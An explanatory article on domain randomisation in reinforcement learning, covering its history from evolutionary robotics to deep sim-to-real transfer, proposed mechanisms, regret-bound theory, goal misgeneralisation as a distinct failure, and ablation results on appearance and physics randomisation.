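# Domain randomisation: how training on varied environments helps agents transfer, and why it can leave their goals undetermined

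## What is domain randomisation, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Domain randomisation is a way of training a machine-learning system on many versions of an environment instead of one. Before each stretch of practice, a program randomly chooses details of the environment, such as the colour of the walls, the weight of a robot's arm or the floor plan of a maze. Researchers hope that a system that copes with all these versions will also cope with one it has never met. Roboticists developed the method because controllers trained in simulation, where practice is cheaper than on real robots, often failed on real machines. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the most widely used remedies, and *FADA* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, calls it "now standard" for walking and whole-body control.

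### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of the systems discussed here use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has set up to be high when things go well. This repeats until the episode ends. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because both the environment and the policy can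 be random, training aims to maximise the expected return.

For a long time, researchers mostly tested a policy in the same environment where it had trained. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this hid how badly many of these policies did when the environment changed slightly.

### Levels, and what the training maximises

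To train an agent on many versions of an environment, the designer first leaves some details open. These details are called free parameters, and *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the positions of walls in a maze and the friction coefficients in a physics task as examples. A level is one version of the environment, with every free parameter fixed. For example, if the free parameters of a robot simulator are friction and lighting, each combination of settings is a level. A level distribution gives the probability of each level occurring. Training and deployment each have their own level distribution, and the two may not match.

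Write $\theta$ for a level, $\Lambda$ for the training distribution, and $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. Domain randomisation then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[ V(\pi;\theta) \right].$$

Domain randomisation chooses the policy with the highest expected return averaged over levels, with each level weighted by how often it comes up. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, identify the average over levels as the key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning.

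A hypothetical delivery robot shows the effect of that average. The robot may encounter a rough floor or a slippery one. A fast policy gets a return of 10 on the rough floor and 2 on the slippery one, where it keeps falling over. A careful policy gets 7 on both. Training only on the rough floor favours the fast policy. If the two floors are equally common, the fast policy averages 6, so training favours the careful one. But if nine levels in ten have a rough floor, the fast policy averages 9.2 and is favoured again, even though it still falls over on slippery floors. Because the objective is only the average return, a rare kind of level has little influence on which policy scores best.

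The designer therefore has to choose $\Lambda$, and the simplest choice is to make all settings equally likely. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) defines domain randomisation as this uniform draw and links it to the principle of insufficient reason, the rule that one should treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. In practice, people use the term more broadly for any distribution that stays fixed while the agent learns, including bell curves or logarithmic scales where those make more sense.

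### The training loop

The procedure adds very little to an ordinary training run:

1. Draw a batch of levels from the fixed distribution. Current simulators run thousands of robots side by side on graphics processors, so each simulated robot can have its own level.
2. Let the current policy act in every level for one episode, and record the observations, actions and rewards.
3. Update the policy with these records, so that actions which led to a higher return become more likely.
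4. Draw fresh levels and repeat, until the average return stops rising.

The update in the third step can be the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the usual robotics set-up, the policy does not receive the friction coefficient or the mass as an input, so it has to act well using only its sensor readings. After training, the designer runs the policy in levels it has not seen, without training it further. Its performance in those levels is called its zero-shot transfer.

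*Humanoid SRL* (2026), a paper on a humanoid robot with extra limbs, follows this recipe closely. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws every parameter independently from its range, including a delay of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 milliseconds between a command and its execution. Muratore and colleagues call redrawing once per episode the most common practice, but say it has no rigorous theoretical justification. There is a practical reason not to redraw more often, though. If the cubes in a stack changed size at every time step, they would keep losing contact or cutting into each other, and the stack would move for reasons unrelated to physics.

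Some designers randomise different quantities at different times. In *Push the Limit* (2026), which trains a full-size humanoid to sprint and corner, the simulator sets some quantities once at start-up, including a mass offset of up to 5 kg either way. It rescales others at each reset and pushes the robot at random every 5 to 10 seconds.

### The gap between simulator and robot

This effort makes sense only because training on real hardware is so hard. Deep reinforcement learning often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, estimated that collecting them on a robot could take thousands of hours, and random exploration can be dangerous on a physical machine. A simulator avoids both problems, but it never matches the real world exactly. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality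 gap.

Aljalbout and colleagues list dozens of sources for the gap between simulation and reality. Simulated limbs are perfectly rigid, while real ones bend and vibrate. Most simulated motors deliver the commanded torque instantly. Few simulators model the battery, although a drop in its voltage lowers the torque that a real joint can produce. Simulators also often underestimate friction, and Muratore and colleagues describe how this leads to motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

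Even small errors in a simulator can matter, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the return, and exploiting a flaw can raise it as much as a real skill can. A policy may therefore score highly by relying on physics that exists only in that simulator.

### From noisy simulations to randomised ones

Roboticists knew of this danger well before deep learning. Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs which worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this warning with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They trained small neural networks by artificial evolution rather than reinforcement learning, keeping and mutating the higher-scoring networks. Their simulators had no noise, the level of noise they had measured on the robot, or twice that level.

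One network from the noise-free simulator scored well by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, which kept it circling the arena without a collision. The real Khepera never turns exactly ninety degrees, so there the network hit things. Too much noise in the simulator could also prevent transfer. A network from the double-noise simulator steered towards a lamp only because the extra noise kept pushing its sensor readings over a threshold. On the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the light.

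Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that a controller can depend on noise that is always present, so the simulator has to differ from trial to trial. Jakobi split a simulation into two parts. One part models things the robot needs, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The other is filler, included only because a simulation must have some value for every variable. The designer should vary the filler so much that no controller can score reliably by using it, and vary the modelled part slightly so that controllers learn to tolerate its inaccuracy.

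Jakobi's demonstration used a T-shaped maze. The Khepera robot passed a light on one side of a corridor and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator had no junction, only two plain corridors. When the virtual robot reached the end of the first, the program rotated it and placed it in the middle of the second. The robot then had a solid wall behind it where the real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the corridor width between 13 and 23 cm and the length of the first corridor between 40 and 60 cm. Controllers that scored reliably in this crude simulation also worked in the real maze.

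Muratore and colleagues cite this early work against the common belief that domain randomisation arrived with deep learning. In their view, the main difference is that recent methods change the simulator's parameters directly, whereas the early ones added noise. That description of the early work fits the 1995 experiments better than the 1997 ones, because corridor width, which the 1997 experiments varied, is reasonably considered a simulator parameter.

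The deep-learning version appeared about twenty years later. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) used reinforcement learning to train a collision-avoidance policy for a small drone with a single ordinary camera as its sensor. The training used no real photographs, only simulated hallways whose textures, lighting and furniture changed at random. The reward increased with the drone's distance from the nearest obstacle, up to a limit. The policy then steered a real drone through real corridors, with some collisions.

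Tobin and colleagues followed in March 2017 with the paper that made the method popular. Their system was a neural network, not an agent, and it learned from labelled images to report where an object stood on a table. They randomised the number and shape of distracting objects, all positions and textures, the lights, the camera's place and angle, and the noise in the image, and this list became a template for later work. The textures were unrealistic flat colours, gradients and checker patterns. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look to the network like one more variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, Díez and Aznar (2026) still credit these two papers with establishing the approach in robotics.

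### What designers randomise

Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, divide domain randomisation into visual randomisation (appearance) and dynamics randomisation (physics). Work on games and mazes also randomises layout.

Appearance includes anything that changes the image without changing the task. For example, *VLK* (2026), which trains a humanoid on rendered views of reconstructed rooms, varies the lighting and the camera.

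Randomising the physics of a simulation varies how things move. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), a robot arm pushes a puck across a table. At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplies the mass of each arm segment by a factor between 0.25 and 4 and the damping of each joint by a factor between 0.2 and 20. The simulated puck weighs between 0.1 and 0.4 kg, while the real one weighs about 0.2 kg. The simulator draws masses on a logarithmic scale, so a segment is as likely to have half its normal mass as double.

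Layout covers where things are and how the space fits together. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the map, picks the artwork and places the characters for every level. In the standard test, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. They count such procedural generation as a form of domain randomisation, although it developed separately.

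Domain randomisation is easy to confuse with three related techniques. Domain adaptation uses data from the place of deployment, such as real photographs, to align the simulated and real domains. System identification narrows the reality gap by measuring the real robot and tuning the simulator to match it, whereas randomisation tries to make the gap harmless. Image augmentation crops, recolours or distorts an observation after the environment has produced it. Randomisation instead changes the settings from which the simulator renders the observation, as *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) explains. Many projects combine several of these techniques.

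### Competence and the right goal

Suppose a designer wants a household robot to fetch a cup, and trains it in thousands of simulated kitchens. The designer varies the wall colours, the floor friction, the weight of the cup and the arrangement of the furniture, but in nearly every kitchen the cup stands beside the sink. The designer then puts the robot in a real home where the cup is on a windowsill.

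The robot might skid on the tiles, get stuck behind a chair or drop the cup. Domain randomisation was invented to prevent such failures of competence. But the robot might also cross the unfamiliar room without trouble, stop at the sink and grab a sponge. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) distinguishes two requirements. A policy must act capably in new situations, and it must use that capability for the goal the designer intended. The robot at the sink meets only the first, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Training with more wall colours and floor types would not have helped, because going to the sink and going to the cup earned the same reward in almost every training kitchen.

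## Why does randomising the environment help a policy transfer?

Domain randomisation could help a policy transfer in at least four ways. Several may operate in the same training run, but each has different implications for when transfer will succeed and what the designer should vary.

### Coverage

The simplest explanation is that the deployment environment falls within the range of training environments. If a simulator draws friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.2, a real floor with a coefficient of 0.8 is within the range the policy trained on. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, describes the aim as training on a distribution broad enough to include the real world.

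If randomisation helps because the training range covers the target environment, a policy should perform well inside that range but may not outside it. The share of training spent near the target should also matter, because rare levels barely affect the average return.

If a task has a hard limit, a policy trained on simulators that closely match reality can still break that limit. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on safe transfer, constructs a case in which every simulator can be arbitrarily close to reality. Training selects the same high-reward action however the designer weights the simulators, and that action exceeds the safety budget on the real system.

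### Nuisance features stop predicting reward

A nuisance feature is something the agent observes that is irrelevant to the task, such as wall colour. An agent may still learn to rely on a nuisance feature that happens to predict reward during training.

Suppose a robot faces two doors. A parcel worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either one, and a lamp hangs over one of them. The robot can walk straight to the door with the lamp. It can also look through the windows first, which always reveals the parcel, but the lost time reduces its return by 1. The table gives the average return of both strategies, and of walking straight to the door without the lamp.

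| Levels in which the lamp marks the right door | Follow the lamp | Avoid the lamp | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 9 |

If the lamp always hangs over the right door, following it earns 10 and looking earns 9, so training teaches the robot to follow the lamp and ignore the windows. In a new building where the lamp hangs over the wrong door, the robot earns nothing. If the simulator instead places the lamp by a coin flip, following it earns only 5 on average, while looking earns 9. A robot that has learned to look will still earn 9 in the new building.

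A few mismatches would not have been enough, because following the lamp still earns 9.5 when it is in the right place 95% of the time. Pushing the match rate below 50% does not help either, because a lamp that always hangs over the wrong door is as reliable a guide as one that always hangs over the right door. The lamp's position carries no information about the parcel only when the match rate is 50%.

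*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* similarly describes domain randomisation as a search for a representation that generalises across environments. A representation is the network's internal summary of what it observes. For the robot at the doors, a good representation would include the view through the windows and leave out the lamp.

If this explanation is right, the randomised appearances need not be realistic. Tobin and colleagues attributed their results to coverage, but their flat colours and checker patterns looked little like real surfaces, so real images seem unlikely to have fallen within the training range. The results make more sense if the network learned from random textures to ignore texture, since real textures should then not affect it much either.

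### Memorised action sequences fail

In a level that never changes, an agent may not need to look at anything. For example, it can solve a fixed maze with ten left-or-right junctions by repeating the same ten turns. If a coin flip sets the correct turn at each junction at the start of every episode, those ten turns solve only one of the 1,024 possible mazes, so the agent has to use what it sees.

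If there are only a few training mazes, a large network can still succeed by memorising them, because it can learn to recognise each maze from the first image and replay the right turns. If this explanation is right, the number of distinct levels should matter even when their range stays the same. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) saw such overfitting when they trained a standard agent on 50 levels of the Procgen maze game. Its return on new mazes fell as training went on, and ended up lower than that of the random policy it had started from.

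### A policy with memory can adapt

The explanations so far apply even to a policy that reacts only to its current observation. A policy with memory can also adapt to the level it is in, which it can often identify from the first moments of an episode.

The delivery robot from the previous section scored 10 on rough floors and 2 on slippery ones with its fast gait, and 7 on either with its careful gait. With both floors equally common, the careful gait was its best fixed choice. A robot with memory could take a few test steps, detect whether its feet slip, and then choose a gait. If the test lowers its score by 0.5, it scores 9.5 on rough floors and 6.5 on slippery ones, for an average of 8.

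Recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, can learn to do this without instruction. Some designers add a separate part for it. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, gave a small network a set of recent transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed. The network turned them into a short summary of the hidden dynamics, and the policy received this summary as an extra input. They tried three ways of training the small network:

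- It could learn to predict the true parameters, which the simulator knows.
- It could learn a summary that helps another network predict the next state.
- It could learn from the policy's own training signal.

The policies with this extra input did better than the one without it in all the tests, including one where a real robot arm pushed a box. No single way of training the small network was best in every test.

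If transfer works through adaptation, a policy should do worse at the start of an episode than later. Memory should also help most when the best action depends strongly on a hidden parameter, and add little if, for example, one gait is best on every floor.

### A guarantee for a finite set of levels

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved limits on how much return a policy trained with domain randomisation can lose in the real world. They modelled each level as a Markov decision process, an environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The simulator has $M$ levels, which share the same finite sets of states and actions and the same rewards but differ in their dynamics. Each episode lasts $H$ steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.

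Their main result rests on four assumptions:

- One of the $M$ levels is exactly the real world, but the designer does not know which.
- The agent observes the full state, but nothing tells it which level it is in.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average return over the $M$ levels, all equally likely. This policy can use the whole history of the episode.
- In every level, an agent that knows the way can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average.

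They measured the loss by what they call the sim-to-real gap. This is the policy's regret in the real world: the best possible return there minus the return that the policy gets. Writing $\theta^*$ for the real world and $\pi_{DR}$ for the randomised policy, the bound is

$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi;\theta^*) - V(\pi_{DR};\theta^*) \;\le\; O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right),$$

where the $O$ hides a constant factor. What matters most is the square root of $H$. A policy that earned nothing at all could have a regret as large as $H$, so a regret that grows like $\sqrt{H}$ means that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

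The regret grows even more slowly if the levels are easy to tell apart, meaning that for every pair of levels there is some state and action for which the next-state probabilities clearly differ. Chen and colleagues showed that the regret then grows at most with the cube of the logarithm of $H$. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tightened this to the logarithm itself. Without clear differences between levels, growth like $\sqrt{H}$ is unavoidable, because Chen and colleagues could construct, for any policy, a set of levels in which its regret is at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

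Suppose some policy has regret of at most $C$ in each of the $M$ levels, so its average regret is at most $C$. The randomised policy has the highest average return, so its average regret is also at most $C$. Its total regret is therefore at most $MC$, and because regret is never negative, its regret in any single level is also at most $MC$. With ten levels and $C=3$, for example, the randomised policy could lose as much as 30 in the real world, but only if it lost nothing in the other nine levels.

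The rest of the proof constructs a policy with a small $C$. If the levels are easy to tell apart, the policy spends the start of the episode finding out which one it is in:

1. It picks two candidate levels, and finds the state and action for which their predictions differ most.
2. It goes to that state and tries the action many times.
3. It discards the candidate that fits the results less well.
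4. It repeats this until one candidate is left, then acts optimally for that level.

If some levels are too similar to tell apart, the policy acts as if the most rewarding candidate is the real one until its observations contradict this. A wrong candidate that goes uncontradicted for a long time does little harm, because its predictions have been roughly right. A trained network need not follow either procedure, since the averaging argument only requires that such a policy exists.

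Both procedures need memory, and Chen and colleagues stress that randomisation without it cannot give this guarantee. For example, suppose a machine has two buttons, and one of them gives a reward of 1 each time the agent presses it. The rewarded button is the left one in half of the levels and the right one in the other half, but the machine always looks the same. Without memory, a policy must press left with the same probability at every step, so in at least one kind of level its expected reward over $H$ steps is at most $H/2$. A policy that remembers whether its first press was rewarded misses at most one reward.

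Memory doesn't help an agent that can't recover from its first mistake. To show why they need the assumption about $D$, Chen and colleagues describe an agent that must choose one of $M$ actions at the start. One action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, and the others lead to dead ends. The agent can't know in advance which action is right in a given level, so any policy fails in most of the levels and misses nearly all the reward there.

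The bound is informative about growth, but its values are very loose. With ten levels, $D=10$ and a hidden constant of 1, it drops below the trivial limit $H$ only for episodes longer than about 1.7 million steps, which is over four hours at 100 steps per second.

### From finite sets to real robots

Friction can take any value in a range, so a realistic simulator has infinitely many levels. Chen and colleagues extended their result to this case, provided that levels close to the real one give the policy similar returns. Part of the bound is then divided by the probability that training draws a level close to the real world, which quantifies the coverage explanation. If such draws become ten times rarer, that part of the bound becomes ten times larger.

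Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, object that this probability is rarely large enough when parameters are continuous. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a level counts as close if every parameter is within the correct tenth of its range. Then a tenth of draws are close with one parameter, one in 100,000 with five independent parameters, and one in ten billion with ten.

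Chen and colleagues give an example of how badly a policy can do when the real world matches a rare training level. With numbers filled in, an agent has 100 steps and two actions. The first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives less than 0.25 in 404 levels and 1 in the one remaining level. Compared with the first action, trying the second once loses more than 0.25 in each of the 404 levels, or more than 101 in total, and gains at most 50 in the remaining level. The policy with the highest average reward therefore never tries the second action. If the real world matches the remaining level, that policy gets 50 out of a possible 100.

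Real robots also violate the theorem's other assumptions. Joint angles and motor torques are continuous. A robot that falls down the stairs may not be able to return to where it was. Cameras and joint sensors show only part of the state, and no setting of the simulator reproduces reality exactly. Neural-network training may also not find the best policy. The theorem helps explain why randomisation can work, but it does not guarantee that it will work for any particular robot.

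Later work has dealt with some of these problems, mostly for linear systems. In the standard test problem, the linear quadratic regulator, states and actions are continuous, and the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, plus noise. The controller is penalised for its squared deviation from a target and its squared effort. For a version with noisy, partial observations, Hu and colleagues proved a regret bound that also grows roughly like $\sqrt{H}$. But their result is for training that minimises the worst regret over all simulators, whereas domain randomisation maximises the average return.

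Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied controllers chosen to minimise average cost over the randomised systems. The designer runs $N$ experiments on the real system, estimates its parameters, and randomises uniformly over a region of plausible values around the estimate. They proved that for large $N$ the controller's extra cost, compared with the best controller, shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

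One of their examples shows how averaging can protect against a wrong estimate. Without control, the true system multiplies its deviation by 1.05 at every step, but the designer estimates 1.01. The optimal controller for 1.01 subtracts only 0.0424 times the deviation at each step, so the true system's deviation still grows by a factor of 1.0076 per step, without limit. Randomising between, say, 0.9 and 1.1 would rule this controller out, because its cost is infinite over part of that range, which makes its average cost infinite. In their simulations, randomisation stabilised systems with fewer experiments than trusting the estimate did, although they could not prove that it should.

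The algorithm they used drew one sample of systems and trained only on that. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, instead drew new systems at every training step. They proved that this method converges to the controller that performs best on average across the systems. For the same amount of computing, it also produced better and more consistent controllers than a fixed sample did. Drawing new systems prevents the controller from fitting the peculiarities of a small sample, which a linear controller can do even though it cannot memorise a list of actions.

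The theorem needs a starting controller that stabilises every system in the range. It also needs the range to be very narrow, at most 1/50,000 wide in the model's units. Roboticists randomise far more widely, for instance varying the mass of an arm segment by a factor of 16.

Xu and Tran wrote in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) that all known bounds for domain randomisation require at least a finite set of actions. The results for linear systems are an exception, but neither the pendulum on a cart that Xu and Tran swing upright nor a walking robot is linear. Fickinger and colleagues instead fit the randomisation distribution to recorded data from the real system. With enough data, the distribution concentrates near the true parameters, which would make levels close to the real one common in training. This works only if the simulator can reproduce the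 real system and the recordings contain situations in which different parameters lead to different outcomes.

### Few training levels make a visible task partly hidden

Chen and colleagues analyse an agent that does not know which level it is in because the designer withholds that information. Ghosh and colleagues showed that similar uncertainty arises whenever the number of training levels is limited, even if the agent's observations contain everything it needs.

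Their example is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map that marks the otter enclosure, or it can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. During training, the robot learns to read every training map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in every training zoo. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would work better, but training has taught it to follow the map.

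The map does show where the otters are, but for a robot that cannot read it reliably, their location is in effect hidden. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this with Bayesian probability. They start with a prior distribution over possible environments, where one environment $\mu$ includes all the levels that the agent might meet. They then update the prior on the evidence $D$ from the training levels. The resulting distribution $P(\mu \mid D)$ gives a weight to every environment that the evidence has not ruled out. If the prior is right, then

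$$\text{expected test return of } \pi \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim P(\mu \mid D)}\left[V(\pi;\mu)\right].$$

A test episode is therefore like one in which somebody draws an environment from this distribution without telling the agent which one. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision process in which the agent cannot see the full state.

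The best policy for such a problem hedges. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game in which an agent has to name the type of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess brings a penalty of 1, and the episode continues until the agent gets it right. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer for each picture, which is ideal on the training pictures because that answer is always right. On a new picture, the agent sometimes gave a wrong answer and repeated it indefinitely.

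For example, suppose the evidence gives one label an 80% chance and another label 20%, and the game stops after 100 guesses. Always guessing the likelier label produces no wrong guesses 80% of the time and 100 the rest of the time, for an average of 20. Switching after a wrong guess reduces the average to 0.2. A policy without memory cannot switch, but it can guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues showed that it should choose labels in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, here 2/3 and 1/3. It then makes about 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

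Hedging can also mean choosing an action that is not the best in any of the possible environments. Peeking is an example, because somebody who knew the zoo would walk straight to the otters. The agent should hedge only where it is unsure, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not have the same effect. Ghosh and colleagues approximated the ideal policy by training four policies on overlapping samples of the levels, with a penalty for disagreeing, and combining them. The combined policy beat a standard one on new levels in three of the four Procgen games they tried.

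Domain randomisation can reduce this uncertainty by supplying unlimited new levels. With enough different maps, the robot would learn to read them. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that randomisation may help because it hides information during training, which gives the policy some practice at acting under uncertainty. But new levels reduce uncertainty only about the features that vary between them. If every training map has north at the top, the robot will not learn to read an upside-down map, however many maps it sees.

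### What has to vary

All of these explanations depend on one condition. Randomisation removes an agent's reliance on a feature only if that feature varies independently of reward. Let $c$ be the feature, such as the position of the lamp, and let $g$ be whatever decides which behaviour earns the reward, such as the position of the parcel. The condition is

$$P(g \mid c) = P(g),$$

so that knowing $c$ does not help to predict $g$.

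Without this independence, each of the four mechanisms can fail. A simulator may include red boxes and lightweight boxes, but if every red box is heavy, it never includes a lightweight red one. A memorised habit survives if it earns the reward in every level, however different the levels look. And if slippery floors are always blue in training, a robot can rely on the colour instead of learning to test the floor with its feet.

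The condition is easy to meet for friction or wall colour, because the designer can draw each one independently. It is harder to meet when a rule in the level generator ties two things together. For example, a simulator could vary the lamp's colour, size and brightness in every level but always hang it over the right door. After a million levels, the robot would have learned to ignore those three properties, but it would still walk to the lamp.

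## How far does randomisation carry a policy to new looks, physics and layouts?

Researchers usually measure how much randomisation helps by running an ablation. They train one system with a given kind of randomisation and another without it, then test both under the same conditions. The results differ for changes in appearance, physics and layout.

### New appearances

Tobin and colleagues tested their object locator on 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric shapes. Its average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so randomisation had narrowed the reality gap but not closed it. The locator was accurate enough for a real robot arm to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

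Their ablations showed which kinds of variation mattered. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply if the images used fewer than 1,000 texture combinations. A network trained without irrelevant objects on the table did almost as well as the full version when the target stood alone, but when a photograph contained other objects, its error was 7.2 cm, against 1.8 cm for the full version. Random camera positions helped a little, and random noise in the image made almost no difference.

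Robots now often use vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot to find out which kinds of randomisation help such models. The five tasks included stacking bowls and pressing a bell. For each task and training setting, the model learned to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations, then controlled the real robot without further training. The real-world tests varied the tablecloth, lighting, objects and their positions, and included up to eight irrelevant objects.

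The table gives success rates averaged over the five tasks. The middle column covers simulated scenes with variations the model had not trained on.

| What varied in training | New simulated scenes | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Wall and table textures | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
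| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and textures | 46.2% | 34.2% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

Changing the geometry of the scene helped more than changing its appearance. Jin and colleagues suggest that geometric changes strengthen the link between the model's visual input and its movements. If the camera and table never move, an object at a given place in the image always requires the same reach, so the model can learn that reach without estimating the object's position in space.

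The ranking may not hold elsewhere, because the benefit of varying a factor depends on how widely the designer varies it and how much the real set-up differs from the simulator's default. Irrelevant objects helped least here but were crucial for Tobin and colleagues. Even the best version failed in most real trials. Its success rates ranged from 11.5% for hitting a block with a hammer to 63.1% for stacking bowls.

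Jin and colleagues also compared the usual practice of redrawing randomised properties once per episode with redrawing them at every simulation step, which doesn't disrupt the physics if only the scene's appearance changes. Redrawing the textures at every step raised real-world success from 15.4% to 21.0%, and redrawing the camera position raised it from 20.8% to 26.7%. The gain for lighting was less than one percentage point. They kept table height and irrelevant objects fixed within each episode, since moving those partway through could make a task impossible.

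They attribute the gain to the model paying more attention to the relevant objects. Redrawing at every step also shows the model many more distinct backgrounds, which may explain part of the gain. With one draw per episode, 100 demonstrations gave it at most 100 backgrounds per task, far fewer than the 1,000 textures Tobin and colleagues needed.

More realistic rendering also improved transfer, mostly in the step from low to medium quality. Reinforcement learning helped much more. A version of the model trained only to imitate demonstrations from an unvaried simulator succeeded in 5.6% of real-world trials. Practice by trial and error in the same simulator raised this by 27.8 points to 33.4%, and randomising the scenes during practice added another 9.4 points, bringing it to 42.8%.

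### New physics

The robot arm in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a random target. Its simulator varied 95 parameters, and the policy was a recurrent network. The table shows the results on the real arm when the researchers stopped varying one parameter or one group of parameters.

| Training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
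|---|---|---|
| Everything varies | 89% | 28 |
| Masses of the arm segments fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

There were few trials, and a 25% success rate over 12 trials is only three successes. Still, the largest drops came from leaving out irregular timing and noisy sensors, which a designer who thinks of physics as masses and friction might overlook.

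A policy without memory failed in all ten real trials when it had trained with fixed physics, but succeeded in 67% of 12 trials when it had trained with random physics. Adding memory raised the success rate by another 22 percentage points. This recurrent policy also succeeded in 91% of trials when the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, a change the simulator had not modelled.

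Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried a much harder task in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 successes, and each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

| Training | Median successes in a row |
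|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No random physics | 2 |
| No unmodelled effects | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |

"Unmodelled effects" covers imperfections missing from the basic simulator, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions, tracking markers that briefly vanish, and small random pushes on the block. Leaving them out hurt performance as much as leaving out random masses and friction, which agrees with the puck experiment. Sensor noise mattered less here because the hand used a precise motion-capture system. When the policy relied on ordinary cameras to locate the block, removing sensor noise from training cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

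The fully randomised policy's ten runs ranged from 1 success to 50, with a median of 13, compared with 50 in simulation. With a ball instead of a block, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had not varied any parameter that governs rolling.

Their experiment also supports the idea that a policy with memory adapts to the level it is in. On the real hand, the recurrent policy had a median of 13, compared with 3.5 for a policy without memory. The two did equally well in a simulator with no randomisation, so memory helped only when the physics was uncertain. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the recurrent network's internal state could be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average, with 80% accuracy. This shows that the network had picked up information about the block's size,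 but not that it used this information to choose its movements.

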